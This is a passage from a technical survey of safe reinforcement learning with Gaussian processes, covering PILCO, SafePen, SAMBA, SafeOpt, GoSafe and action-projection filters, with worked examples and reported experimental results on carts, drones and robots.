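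2. Pass the joint distribution of state and control through the GP. Find the exact mean μ_Δ and covariance Σ_Δ of the predicted change in state, and discard everything else about its distribution.
3. Add the change to the state. The new mean is μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + μ_Δ, and the new covariance is Σₜ = Σₜ₋₁ + Σ_Δ + cov(xₜ₋₁, Δ) + cov(Δ, xₜ₋₁).

The second step is possible because the squared-exponential kernel is easy to integrate. At a known input, the GP's mean prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each data point. When the input is uncertain, the weights stay the same, and each kernel value is replaced by its average over the input distribution.

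The earlier example had a single observation, y = 1 at x = 0. At exactly x = 1, the prediction had mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.80. If the input is instead Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the mean falls to 0.55 and the standard deviation rises to 0.84. Of the new variance of 0.70, about 0.59 comes from the model's uncertainty about the function and 0.11 from uncertainty about the input.

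The covariance terms in the third step let the policy reduce the predicted uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts that the cart will be at the target with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, which is a variance of 0.04 square metres. If we ignore velocity, and the controller moves the cart halfway back to the target at each step with a model error of variance 0.01, the change in position has variance 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its covariance with the position is −0.5 × 0.04 = −0.02. The new variance is therefore 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.02. Without control, it would have been 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

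The wall is 20 centimetres past the target, so the probability of being on the safe side of it is 92% with the controller and 81% without. The controller's gains therefore affect the predicted risk through the variance as well as the mean.

Every quantity in this chain is a smooth function of the policy parameters, so PILCO can differentiate it exactly. For the mean,

dμₜ/dθ = (∂μₜ/∂μₜ₋₁)(dμₜ₋₁/dθ) + (∂μₜ/∂Σₜ₋₁)(dΣₜ₋₁/dθ) + ∂μₜ/∂θ,

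and a similar formula holds for the covariance. The program applies these formulas from the first step to the last. The policy gradients described earlier come from sampled episodes and get noisier as the number of parameters grows, while this gradient has no sampling noise. It is still the gradient of an approximation, and a single Gaussian describes some predictions badly, for instance when an episode could go either of two ways.

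### From a penalty to a safety check

The first attempt to make PILCO avoid obstacles used penalties. Deisenroth, Rasmussen and Fox (2011), in *Learning to Control a Low-Cost Manipulator using Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, taught a $370 robot arm to stack foam blocks. They placed a smooth penalty around each block already in the tower. The learner included these penalties when predicting the cost of an episode, so it could avoid the tower without first hitting it.

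With the penalties, collisions during training fell from 75 in 200 trials to 7 in 200. The arm also placed between 70% and 97% of blocks successfully, depending on the block, compared with between 33% and 50% without the penalties. Safety and performance improved together here because knocking the tower was also the main way to fail. But every policy the optimisation produced ran on the real arm, whatever its predicted risk, and someone had to choose the weight of the penalty.

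SafePen deals with both problems. It starts from the safety probability Q(θ), the chance that every state in an episode is safe. With moment matching, the state at step t is Gaussian, so the probability qₜ that it lies in the safe set S is the share of that Gaussian inside S. This is easy to calculate when the limits are simple bounds on the state variables. Polymenakos and colleagues then approximate Q by a product over the T steps of the episode,

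Q(θ) ≈ q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

The gradient follows from the product rule:

∇Q = Σₜ ∇qₜ · Πᵢ≠ₜ qᵢ.

Each ∇qₜ comes from the same chain of derivatives that PILCO uses for its cost. The learner maximises

J(θ) = R(θ) + ξQ(θ),

where R is the expected total reward that the model predicts and ξ is the weight on safety. A policy can have the highest J and still be dangerous, provided its reward is high enough. After the optimisation, SafePen therefore checks Q on its own:

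1. If Q is above the safety threshold, run the policy for one episode, add the data and refit the GP. If Q is also above a second, higher limit, the policy is needlessly cautious, so reduce ξ by a constant factor.
2. If Q is below the threshold, do not run the policy. Increase ξ by a constant factor and optimise again.

The paper uses ε for both the threshold that Q must exceed (0.9) and the largest risk allowed (0.1). In the later thesis, Polymenakos writes the threshold as 1 − ε. Here ε will mean the allowed risk and 1 − ε the safety threshold.

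Suppose one policy has R = 20 and Q = 0.7, and another has R = 18 and Q = 0.95. With ξ = 5, the first scores 23.5 and the second 22.75, so the optimiser picks the first and the check blocks it. If ξ doubles to 10, the scores become 27 and 27.5, so the optimiser picks the second policy, which passes the check and runs. The designer only has to state the acceptable risk, and the program finds a value of ξ that meets it.

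The check has no effect on the first episodes, because the learner needs data before it has a model. SafePen collects this data with random actions, as PILCO does. If random actions could break the machine, the first data would have to come from another source, such as a cautious controller.

### Multiplying 25 steps

Small risks add up over a long episode. If each of 25 steps is safe with probability 0.995, the product is 0.995²⁵ = 0.882, which is below a threshold of 0.9, so the policy is not run. With 0.996 per step, the product is 0.905 and the policy passes. An episode of 50 steps would need about 0.998 per step to pass.

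Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent, but unsafe steps tend to occur together. If every episode were either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the first policy would be safe in 99.5% of episodes and would easily pass. At the other extreme, if no episode contained more than one unsafe step, the probability of a safe episode would be 1 − 25 × 0.005 = 0.875. The product, 0.882, is close to this worst case.

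The approximation is therefore conservative. It can reject a safe policy, but if the values of qₜ are correct, it will almost never accept an unsafe one. Suppose two cars would be in a junction together in 3% of episodes, each time for the same four steps. The true safety probability is 0.97, but the product counts the same accident four times and gives 0.97⁴ = 0.885, so the policy fails the check.

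A second independence assumption works in the opposite direction. Deisenroth and Rasmussen point out that PILCO treats the model's uncertainty as independent noise at every step, which can understate it. If the model is wrong about the cart's friction, it is wrong in the same way throughout the episode. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step produce a total standard deviation of 5 centimetres after 25 steps, but a shared error produces one of 25 centimetres. This affects the individual values of qₜ, so combining them cautiously cannot be relied on to correct it.

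### Two cars at a junction

In the 2019 version of the paper, Polymenakos and colleagues tested SafePen on a simulated road junction. Two cars approach at about 10 metres per second from 50 to 70 metres away. The learner controls one of them and has to cross quickly by accelerating or braking. A state is unsafe if both cars are within a set distance of the junction, for example 10 metres. Each episode lasts 25 seconds, in half-second steps, and the allowed risk is 10%.

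They compared SafePen with a version of PILCO that has a fixed penalty and no check. Each method had 48 runs of up to 15 episodes, or 720 episodes in all:

| Method | Collisions | Episodes run | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 1 | 614 | 720 | 85.3% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 20 | 81 | 720 | 11.3% | 9.96 |

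The cost function measures only driving performance, so the learner with the smallest penalty looks best by this measure, even though it simply drove through the junction and usually hit the other car.

SafePen stayed well within its allowed risk. Its collision rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.4% for the best fixed penalty, a difference small enough to be chance. The fixed penalty's cost was 11% higher. SafePen therefore appears to have been about as safe as a well-chosen penalty and to have performed somewhat better. Its main advantage is that nobody had to find the right penalty. Doubling the fixed weight from 10 to 20 more than doubled the number of collisions, which few designers would expect. The larger penalty may have made the optimisation harder.

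The check can also stop learning. In one of the 48 runs, SafePen never found a policy that passed the check, so it never drove after the initial data collection. In another example, the check blocked the first five policies but allowed later ones.

A separate test isolated the rule for adjusting ξ by using the same smooth penalty in every version. With ξ fixed at 5 there were 36 collisions in 240 episodes, and with ξ fixed at 10 there were none. SafePen had 1 collision in 97 episodes when it started from 5, and 2 in 138 when it started from 10. A version that could only raise ξ, starting from 5, had none in 138. Average costs were between 12.7 and 14.5 for every version except the one with ξ fixed at 5. The adaptive rule was no safer than the best fixed value, but it led to far fewer collisions than keeping ξ at a poor starting value.

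### Which objective to optimise

The safety check needs Q itself, but the optimiser can use any objective that leads it to policies with a high Q. If each of 25 steps is safe with probability 0.5, Q is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and its gradient is too small to guide the search. The logarithm of Q has its maximum at the same policy and avoids this problem because its gradient is Σₜ ∇qₜ/qₜ, where qₜ is the probability that step t is safe.

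Polymenakos and colleagues compared four objectives on the junction: the product, its logarithm, the sum of the qₜ, and the smooth penalties from the block-stacking work. They ran each one 32 times, with up to 15 episodes per run.

| Safety objective | Collisions | Episodes run | Collision rate | Average cost | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (Q) | 12 | 327 | 3.7% | 8.75 | 0 |
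| Smooth penalty | 8 | 412 | 1.9% | 9.19 | 0 |
| Logarithm of Q | 4 | 166 | 2.4% | 8.78 | 4 |
| Sum of qₜ | 11 | 315 | 3.5% | 9.28 | 6 |

All four were well within the allowed 10%, as expected, since the same check applies to each. The logarithm did not show its theoretical advantage, because four of its runs never produced an acceptable controller, and the sum did even worse.

The sum can also rank a policy that always crashes above one that sometimes finishes safely. Over 25 steps, a policy that is certain to crash at one step and perfectly safe at the other 24 scores 24. A policy that is safe with probability 0.95 at every step scores only 23.75, although it completes 28% of its episodes safely. Polymenakos and colleagues chose the product, partly because it matches what the check measures. The smooth penalty is also a good choice, since it solved every run with the lowest collision rate,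 though at a slightly higher cost.

### Heating two rooms and swimming

An extended version of the paper adds two harder simulations. In both, SafePen optimised the sum of the qₜ, although their product had done better at the junction.

The first was a heating problem with seven state variables, in which two rooms share one air supply. Room 1 starts at 15°C and has to reach 20°C, while room 2 is already at 20°C and must stay below 20.5°C. Heating room 1 too quickly overheats room 2. The simulator's parameters came from measurements at the University of Oxford, and the learner started with 72 hours of data from random actions. It then ran five episodes of 12 hours each, with an allowed risk of 5%. Polymenakos and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times.

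Plain PILCO broke the temperature limit in an average of 4.5 of its 5 episodes. SafePen never broke it, and its temperature error was 0.95 degrees, almost the same as PILCO's 0.94. A fixed penalty also prevented every violation, but its error was 1.24 degrees. SafePen did best here, though 50 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true risk of up to about 6%.

The second task was a simulated swimming robot with two joints and eight state variables. Without limits, the learner often found a gait in which the robot bent its first joint with full force, used its body as a single paddle, and then got stuck in that position. Polymenakos and colleagues therefore limited the joint angles and set the allowed risk at 10%. After ten random episodes, each method had up to ten more, with 25 steps in each:

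| Method | Episodes with a violation (of 10) | Unsafe steps in total | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePen | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.63 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 1 | 7.4 | 59.2 | 10.63 |
| Fixed penalty, ξ = 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.80 |

These averages over ten runs exclude the initial random episodes. Neither fixed weight gave a good compromise, while SafePen's results fell between theirs without a search for a weight. Polymenakos and colleagues note that SafePen broke the limits as often as its risk level allows.

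A policy passes the check only if the product of its 25 probabilities exceeds 0.9, which requires the model to predict fewer than 0.11 unsafe steps per episode. The robot averaged 0.32, about three times as many. Because results varied widely between runs, this is only weak evidence that the model underestimated the robot's risk. At the junction, the product was a cautious estimate, so it would have hidden a moderate error of this kind.

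### The SafePILCO package

Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) released the method as *SafePILCO*, an open-source Python package. The original PILCO code was in MATLAB with hand-written gradients, so anyone adding a new type of controller or reward had to derive its gradients first. SafePILCO calculates them automatically and connects to a standard collection of test problems. Its safety objective is the product Q.

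In the accompanying experiments, the safety check blocked an average of 1.4 out of 8 episodes on a version of the junction task with a 5% allowed risk, and there were no collisions. On the heating task, it blocked none and there were no violations. On the swimmer, with an allowed risk of 20% and a joint limit of 95 degrees, it blocked an average of 1.1 out of 12 episodes. There were 0.4 violations per run on average, and the reported spread implies that four of the ten runs had exactly one. This rate is well below the allowed risk, unlike the rate in the earlier swimmer experiment.

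The user guide is frank about where the method stops working:

- The learner must observe the full state. A little measurement noise does no harm, but performance gets worse as the noise grows.
- The reward must be a known formula whose average under a Gaussian is easy to calculate. Many standard tasks do not have one, so the package trains on a substitute that the user designs.
- The dynamics must be smooth. Contact between objects breaks this assumption, and so does a system that switches between modes.
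- The starting state must not vary too much, because a single Gaussian then says little about where the system will go. For one pendulum task, Polymenakos and colleagues had to narrow the range of starting positions.

They also advise users to treat a mismatch between the calculated risk and the observed violations as a sign that the model has failed or the constraint is badly written. This is good advice, but somebody has to watch for violations, and on a real machine each one may do damage.

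### Limiting the worst episodes

Q counts how many episodes contain an accident and ignores how bad the accidents are. Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues (2022), in *SAMBA*, also start from PILCO but limit the severity of the worst episodes. Their measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a total safety cost Z and a level α,

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) },

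which is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes. With α = 0, it is the ordinary expected cost.

Policy A from earlier jams the cart against the wall for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred, and policy B brushes the wall for one step in one episode out of five. In the worst 5% of A's episodes, a fifth cost 50 and the rest cost nothing, so its CVaR is 10. In the worst 5% of B's episodes, all cost 1, so its CVaR is 1. A has the higher safety probability, but it is ten times as bad as B on CVaR and 2.5 times as bad on expected cost.

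SAMBA differs from SafePen in three other ways. It replaces moment matching with episodes sampled from the GP, so predicted states no longer have to be Gaussian. Its policy is a small neural network trained on these episodes by actor–critic methods. The learner also receives a bonus for exploring, the design of which affects safety.

A typical exploration bonus rewards the learner for going where the model is most uncertain. For a safe learner, those places are often dangerous, since it has little data about the places it avoids. SAMBA instead bases its bonus on how much the GP's prediction at a point would change if one existing observation were removed, averaged over all the observations. Far from the data, removing an observation barely changes the prediction, so the bonus is close to zero. The bonus is larger near the data, which encourages the learner to explore around places it already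 knows.

SAMBA has no check before a policy runs. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues accept some violations during learning so as to avoid strict assumptions about the dynamics and the need for a safe policy at the start. An earlier version of the paper, by Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020), compares it with other methods on three simulated systems. These are some of the results on the simplest, a pendulum with an unsafe region:

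| Method | Steps of experience | Safety cost while learning | Unsafe steps per 10,000 in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1,000,000 | 58,000 | 4,700 |
| Policy gradient with a safety constraint (SPPO) | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 1,700 |
| PILCO variant with a safety constraint | 1,800 | 20 | 1,700 |
| SAMBA | 1,600 | 10 | 1,500 |

Nearly all of the very large saving in experience comes from the GP model. The constrained PILCO variant needed almost as few steps as SAMBA without the exploration bonus. However, SAMBA halved the already low safety cost of learning.

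SAMBA's final policy still spent 15% of its time in the unsafe region. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues reply that a CVaR constraint limits the average cost of bad episodes and doesn't forbid violations. On a cart with a double pendulum, SAMBA was the only one of ten methods to meet the CVaR limit. On a robot arm reaching for a target, SAMBA and SPPO both met it, but SAMBA's return was lower (−2.27 against −1.51). Meeting the limit is an achievement, but a CVaR constraint is the wrong kind for a machine that a single unsafe step can ruin.

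### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the learned model, but for more than a single risk estimate. In *ActSafe* (2025), the learner is optimistic about the unknown dynamics when it plans what to try, but pessimistic about the safety constraints. If a cart's mass is unknown, for example, the learner could plan with the most promising of the plausible masses while keeping the cart clear of the wall for all of them.

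*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a GP to model only the residual, the part of the dynamics that a known model does not explain. The method assumes that the true residual stays within β standard deviations of the GP's mean with probability at least 1 − δ. It uses this bound to construct a set of states that the system, once inside, will never leave, with the same probability. This guarantee has no time limit, unlike SafePen's Q, which covers one episode of fixed length. The method directs the learner toward states where the GP is uncertain, and a safety layer filters the learner's choices.

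A filter of this kind acts while the policy runs, so it can intervene partway through an episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) likewise combines a GP with a shield, which is a safeguard that can override the policy's actions. SafePen, by contrast, makes one decision before the episode starts, so nothing interrupts the run if the model is wrong.

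*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many complete dynamics functions from the GP and requires the policy to satisfy the constraints under all of them. Each function stays fixed, so a sample that is wrong about the cart's friction is wrong in the same way at every step, whereas PILCO treats model errors as independent noise at each step. With enough samples, at least one function will, with high probability, be close to the true dynamics everywhere, so a policy that is safe under all of them should also be safe on the real system.

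To have a 95% chance of at least one close enough draw, the learner needs about 3/p samples, where p is the probability that a single draw is close enough. That means 299 samples if p is one in a hundred, and about three million if p is one in a million. The paper notes that its bound can be large and describes it as a conservative worst case, which results from giving a formal guarantee for a very general class of systems.

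## Modelling each policy's safety directly, without a model of the system

SafePen estimates risk using a learned model of how the machine moves, but a fourth approach does without one. It uses a Gaussian process to predict, from the policy parameters θ, a single number measured over a whole episode, such as how close the cart comes to the wall. Each episode adds one data point, and the learner runs only policies that are safe even under a pessimistic estimate.

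Polymenakos and colleagues note that this approach generally needs a simple controller with very few parameters, but can in principle handle complicated dynamics. These can include slipping, collisions and switches between modes, provided that similar parameters still give similar results.

The underlying technique is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model, usually a GP, to find good settings for an expensive experiment in few trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and others tuned a robot's gait. A common rule is to try the θ with the highest value of m(θ) + βs(θ), where m is the GP's mean, s is its standard deviation and β is a positive number. This favours policies with high predicted performance or high uncertainty. But the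 most uncertain policies are those least like any tried so far, and many of them fail on a real machine.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which applies the same kind of model but stays among policies it can show to be safe. Let f(θ) be the measured quantity, which must not fall below a threshold τ. The designer supplies a finite list of candidate policies, at least one policy known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much f can change per unit of change in θ. Each round has five steps:

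1. For every candidate, calculate the confidence interval m(θ) ± βs(θ). Keep only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so that the bounds never loosen. Call the lower end l(θ) and the upper end u(θ).
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new policy θ′ joins if l(θ) − L·d(θ, θ′) ≥ τ for some θ already in the set, where d is the distance between them.
3. Find the safe policies that may be the best, which are those with u(θ) at least as high as the highest l in the set.
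4. Find the safe policies that may enlarge the set. These are the ones that would add at least one new policy in step 2 if their true value turned out to be u(θ).
5. Among all the policies from steps 3 and 4, run the one with the widest interval, and update the GP.

The search can stop once all these intervals are narrower than a chosen precision. It then returns the safe policy with the highest lower bound.

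Suppose the cart's spring gain stays at 4, the learner tunes only the braking gain θ₂, and f is the cart's smallest distance from the wall, measured without noise, with a safety threshold of zero. The first run uses a braking gain of 2 and leaves 3.7 centimetres. For non-negative gains, this distance changes by at most 79 centimetres per unit of θ₂, so L = 79, and the learner can certify every gain within 3.7/79 ≈ 0.05 of 2 as safe.

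Running the cart at a gain of 2.05 leaves 4.7 centimetres between it and the wall, which certifies gains up to 0.06 higher. The steps get longer as the cart stays further from the wall, and nine runs are enough to certify gains up to 3. When the search lowers the gain instead, its steps shrink as it approaches about 1.82, where the cart would touch the wall. With noisy measurements, SafeOpt uses the lower bound l instead of the measured distance, so it advances more slowly.

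Step 4 is there because the most informative policies are often not the best ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler learner that also stayed inside the safe set but always ran the policy with the highest upper bound. On 100 random test functions, the simpler learner did worse on average. It sometimes skipped low-scoring policies at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

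They also used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries. The task was to find electrode positions that gave a strong response, without ever choosing one whose response fell below a minimum. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation soon chose a position that failed this requirement, while both safe learners explored much of the set they could safely reach. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) built on SafeOpt and reported better performance and faster convergence.

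### The best policy it can reach

Sui and colleagues' theorem assumes that L is correct, the noise is bounded, and f is smooth enough for the chosen kernel. For a suitable β, two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Every policy that SafeOpt runs satisfies f(θ) ≥ τ.
- After a finite number of trials, the policy it returns is within ε of the best one in the *reachable set*.

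To construct the reachable set, start with the known safe policies. Add every θ′ for which some θ in the set satisfies

f(θ) − ε − L·d(θ, θ′) ≥ τ,

and repeat until nothing more qualifies. A learner that knows f only to within ε cannot show that any policy outside this set is safe, so Sui and colleagues do not expect SafeOpt to find the best policy overall.

The reachable set can be smaller than the safe region around the start. Suppose the candidates for a single gain are 0.01 apart, with L = 2, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0. Any new candidate is at least 0.01 from those already in the set, so the search can advance only from policies where f is at least 0.05 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.07. If f dips to 0.06, the search stops there even though the policies in the dip are safe.

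The probability δ covers the entire search, so with δ = 0.05, the chance that SafeOpt ever runs an unsafe policy is at most 5%. SafePen's allowed risk applies to each episode separately, so an allowed risk of 10% could mean a 79% chance of at least one accident in 15 independent episodes. But f is the value without noise, so a policy can meet SafeOpt's threshold on average and still have a bad episode. Stenger and colleagues define safe Bayesian optimisation more strictly, requiring every noisy measurement to meet the limit.

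The performance guarantee takes effect much later than the safety guarantee. It requires a number of trials that grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable candidates and to 1/ε². With thousands of candidates, this is far more trials than anyone would run on a real machine.

### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, made the first application of SafeOpt to a real robot. They dropped the Lipschitz constant, since it was one more number to tune, and relied on the GP alone. A policy counts as safe if

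m(θ) − βs(θ) ≥ τ.

To decide whether a policy might enlarge the safe set, the algorithm updates the GP as if running the policy had given the result u(θ), then counts how many new policies would be classified as safe.

With τ = 0 and β = 2, a policy with a predicted mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the learner may run it. A policy with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a lower bound of 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the learner must not run it, even though its predicted performance is higher. According to the model, the chance of falling below the threshold is about 0.1% for the allowed policy and 4.8% for the refused one.

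The policy may be excluded only temporarily. If a trial of a similar policy reduces the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.2 and leaves the mean at 0.5, the lower bound rises to 0.1 and the excluded policy becomes available.

The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The learner tuned two gains, of the same kind as the cart's, that controlled the drone's position along one horizontal axis. The drone's own proprietary software carried out the commands, so Berkenkamp and colleagues had no accurate model of the whole system. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre, and its score combined tracking error with control effort.

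The candidates were 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive values certain to cause a crash. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), which was stable but performed poorly. It first tried gains close to the start, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising area. After 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of scored flight, it had found gains that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. None of the gains it tried scored below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with (0.1, 0.1), the most uncertain candidate, which makes the drone unstable.

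This is an impressive result for so little flying, but it comes from one search on one drone. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% per trial.

The printed formula for the score is also wrong. It subtracts 95% of the starting controller's score from the new controller's, but these scores are negative, so the starting controller would fall just below the threshold of zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues presumably meant to set the threshold slightly below the starting performance. They explain that if the two were equal, the algorithm could not classify any neighbouring policy as safe.

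They used poor performance as a sign of danger, because an unstable controller usually scores badly if the trial is long enough. This can miss some dangers, since a cart that arrives quickly but brushes the wall could score well. Polymenakos and colleagues describe a later extension that handles several constraints, provided that each trial measures how close the policy came to breaking each one. The cart's learner could then model arrival time and distance from the wall separately, and run only policies whose lower bound on the distance was acceptable.

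### Policies with unpredictable results

SafeOpt's basic model assumes that the noise is equally large for every policy. On real robots, some policies give much the same result every time and others are erratic. In 2013, Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, in *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization*, addressed this with two Gaussian processes, one for a policy's expected cost and one for the logarithm of its noise variance. The learner can then choose the policy that minimises

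expected cost + κ × standard deviation.

A positive κ favours predictable policies, and a negative one favours gambles. The user can change κ after learning without running any new trials.

Kuindersma and colleagues tested this on a real uBot-5, the balancing robot that Thomas and colleagues had simulated. A swinging 3.3-kilogram mass hit the robot, which had to recover its balance by moving its arms. The policy had three parameters. After 45 trials, about two and a half minutes of experience, they selected policies with different values of κ and ran each ten times. The policy for κ = 2 recovered reliably, while the one for κ = −2 failed about half the time, so the model had correctly predicted which was riskier.

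But their method doesn't guarantee that it will avoid unsafe policies. It has no safety threshold, and the first 15 trials used random parameters. A loose rig attached to the ceiling kept the robot from hitting the ground. In a second experiment, the robot learned to lift a heavy bottle and lost its balance in 3 of 30 trials. Low variance also doesn't make a policy safe, since a policy that falls the same way every time has low variance.

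*Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, by Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues, presents another method that balances high average return against low variance. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2023) combines this approach with safe learning and tests it on a real precision-motion system of the kind used to make semiconductors.

### Crossing a gap between safe regions

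SafeOpt can follow a safe region of almost any shape, including the non-convex sets of stabilising gains that make projection difficult, as long as it can move between parts of the region through safe policies. If a band of unsafe policies separates one part from where the search starts, SafeOpt never finds that part, even if the best policy is there.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that SafeOpt treats each trial as something that cannot be interrupted. On a robot, however, a program can watch the state and take over before anything goes wrong. GoSafe uses this in three stages:

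1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state until it can neither enlarge the safe set nor find a better candidate.
2. Vary the starting state as well as the parameters, always within what the model considers safe. This shows which states each known policy can recover from, so that it can serve as a backup.
3. Try parameters from anywhere, including ones that may be unsafe. If the robot reaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, switch to that backup. If the trial finishes without a switch, add the new parameters to the safe set and return to stage 1.

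The learner could try an unknown pair of gains on the cart and switch back to a familiar pair while the cart was still slow enough and far enough from the wall to stop.

Baumann and colleagues prove the same kind of safety guarantee for GoSafe as for SafeOpt. They also prove that GoSafe finds the best policy overall, to within ε, if that policy keeps the robot inside the states for which the learner can establish a backup. A policy that leaves those states briefly but harmlessly triggers the backup, so GoSafe may never classify it as safe. The proof also assumes that the state is monitored continuously. In practice the program only samples the state, so it has to switch to the backup a little early.

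They tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm, and tuned two gains. Stage 1 took 20 trials and stage 2 another 100. In stage 3, the backup ended most trials early, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell in this run or in repeated runs.

A standard method that allows failures during the search found a similarly good controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Baumann and colleagues had given that method a smoother model so that it would explore faster, which may have contributed to its failures. GoSafe needed over a hundred extra trials for a small improvement, so it makes most sense when a failure is very damaging. GoSafeOpt, a later method, is designed to make the same kind of global search practical on systems with more state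 variables.

### A safe start and a handful of gains

All these versions of SafeOpt need a safe policy to start from. Baumann and colleagues say that a simulation or knowledge of the machine can often provide one. Projection requires more, because the designer has to know a whole safe region rather than one safe policy. SafePen needs neither, but its random first episodes may be more dangerous than a mediocre controller.

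The number of parameters is a more serious restriction. The quadrotor's 10,000 candidates form a 100-by-100 grid, and the same resolution for ten gains would require 10²⁰ candidates. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the grid by choosing from a continuous range, but the learner still has to find out how the result varies with every parameter. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on hardware, and the vast majority adjusted fewer than ten parameters. The usual defence is that many controllers don't have more. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) puts the typical number at a few to several tens, and lists tuning more parameters and ensuring safety during tuning as topics for further research.

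By 2026, researchers had used safe Bayesian optimisation on quadrotors, rotary drives and legged robots. One version retuned a quadrotor as its dynamics changed. Still, 57 of the 110 studies used basic Bayesian optimisation, without safe exploration or any other extension.

Most users of SafeOpt set β to 2 or 3 by habit, which often invalidates the formal guarantee. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), published in 2024, instead relies on a known limit on the noise and a known limit, L, on how fast f can change. If the noise never exceeds 1 centimetre, the cart's first measurement of 3.7 centimetres means the true distance is at least 2.7 centimetres. With L = 79, this certifies braking gains within 0.03 of the starting value, whatever the GP predicts. Researchers have used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller, but Stenger and colleagues warn that finding a valid L is not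 easy. They suggest estimating it from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis.

*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) uses a simpler method than GoSafe's learned backups. Before a trial, a stability check rules out some of the dangerous gains, much as a known region does in projection. During the trial, a detector stops the robot if its motion starts to diverge. But the detector reacts only once a trial has begun to go wrong, so stopping at that point has to be enough to prevent damage.

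## Does projection distort what is learned?

SafePen and SafeOpt either run a policy unchanged or do not run it. Projection changes the policy or its actions, so the learner must train on behaviour other than its own. Defenders say projection alters only the unsafe part of a step. Critics object that the learner then optimises something other than what the machine executes.

The objection is weaker for the methods described so far, which project parameters, than for methods that project every action while the policy runs. With parameter projection, the machine runs the projected policy, so the next batch of data comes from that policy. The search can still stop at the wrong point, which is the reason for compatible projection. PCPO's two versions do stop at different points.

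### Filtering each action

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. If the policy outputs a in state s, the executed action ā is the point that

minimises ½‖ā − a‖², subject to ā ∈ U(s).

The set U(s) has to look ahead. It contains only those actions after which the machine can stay safe from then on.

Suppose the cart passes the target at 1 metre per second, 20 centimetres from the wall. Its motor can brake with 10 newtons, and the controller acts every tenth of a second. A push of u newtons towards the wall moves the cart 0.1 + 0.005u metres in one step and leaves it with a speed of 1 + 0.1u metres per second. The cart can still stop in time if (1 + 0.1u)²/20 ≤ 0.1 − 0.005u, which holds for pushes of up to about 3 newtons. If the policy outputs a push of 5 newtons, the filter reduces it to about 3 newtons.

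*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, analyses how projection affects two families of learning algorithm. The first is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run cost Q(s, a) of each action and picks the action with the lowest cost. If a filter then projects that action onto the safe set, the result is the nearest safe action, which may not be the safe action with the lowest cost.

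In the small problem that Thomas and colleagues used to compare projections, for example, the feasible point nearest to the unconstrained minimum is a corner of the feasible triangle, but the best feasible point lies elsewhere on the edge. With a single force and an objective that has only one local minimum, the two points coincide and clipping does no harm.

The learner also observes only safe actions, so it has to guess the values of Q outside the safe set and may project a minimum that doesn't exist. Gros and colleagues recommend minimising Q directly over the safe actions, which avoids both problems.

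### Correcting the gradient

The second family is policy gradients. For a policy without noise, the usual gradient multiplies two things: how the output changes with θ, and how the advantage A (in reward, not cost) changes with the action. A filter adds a link to this chain, because the executed action may not change as much as the output does. The correct gradient is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇ₐA(s, ā)], with M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

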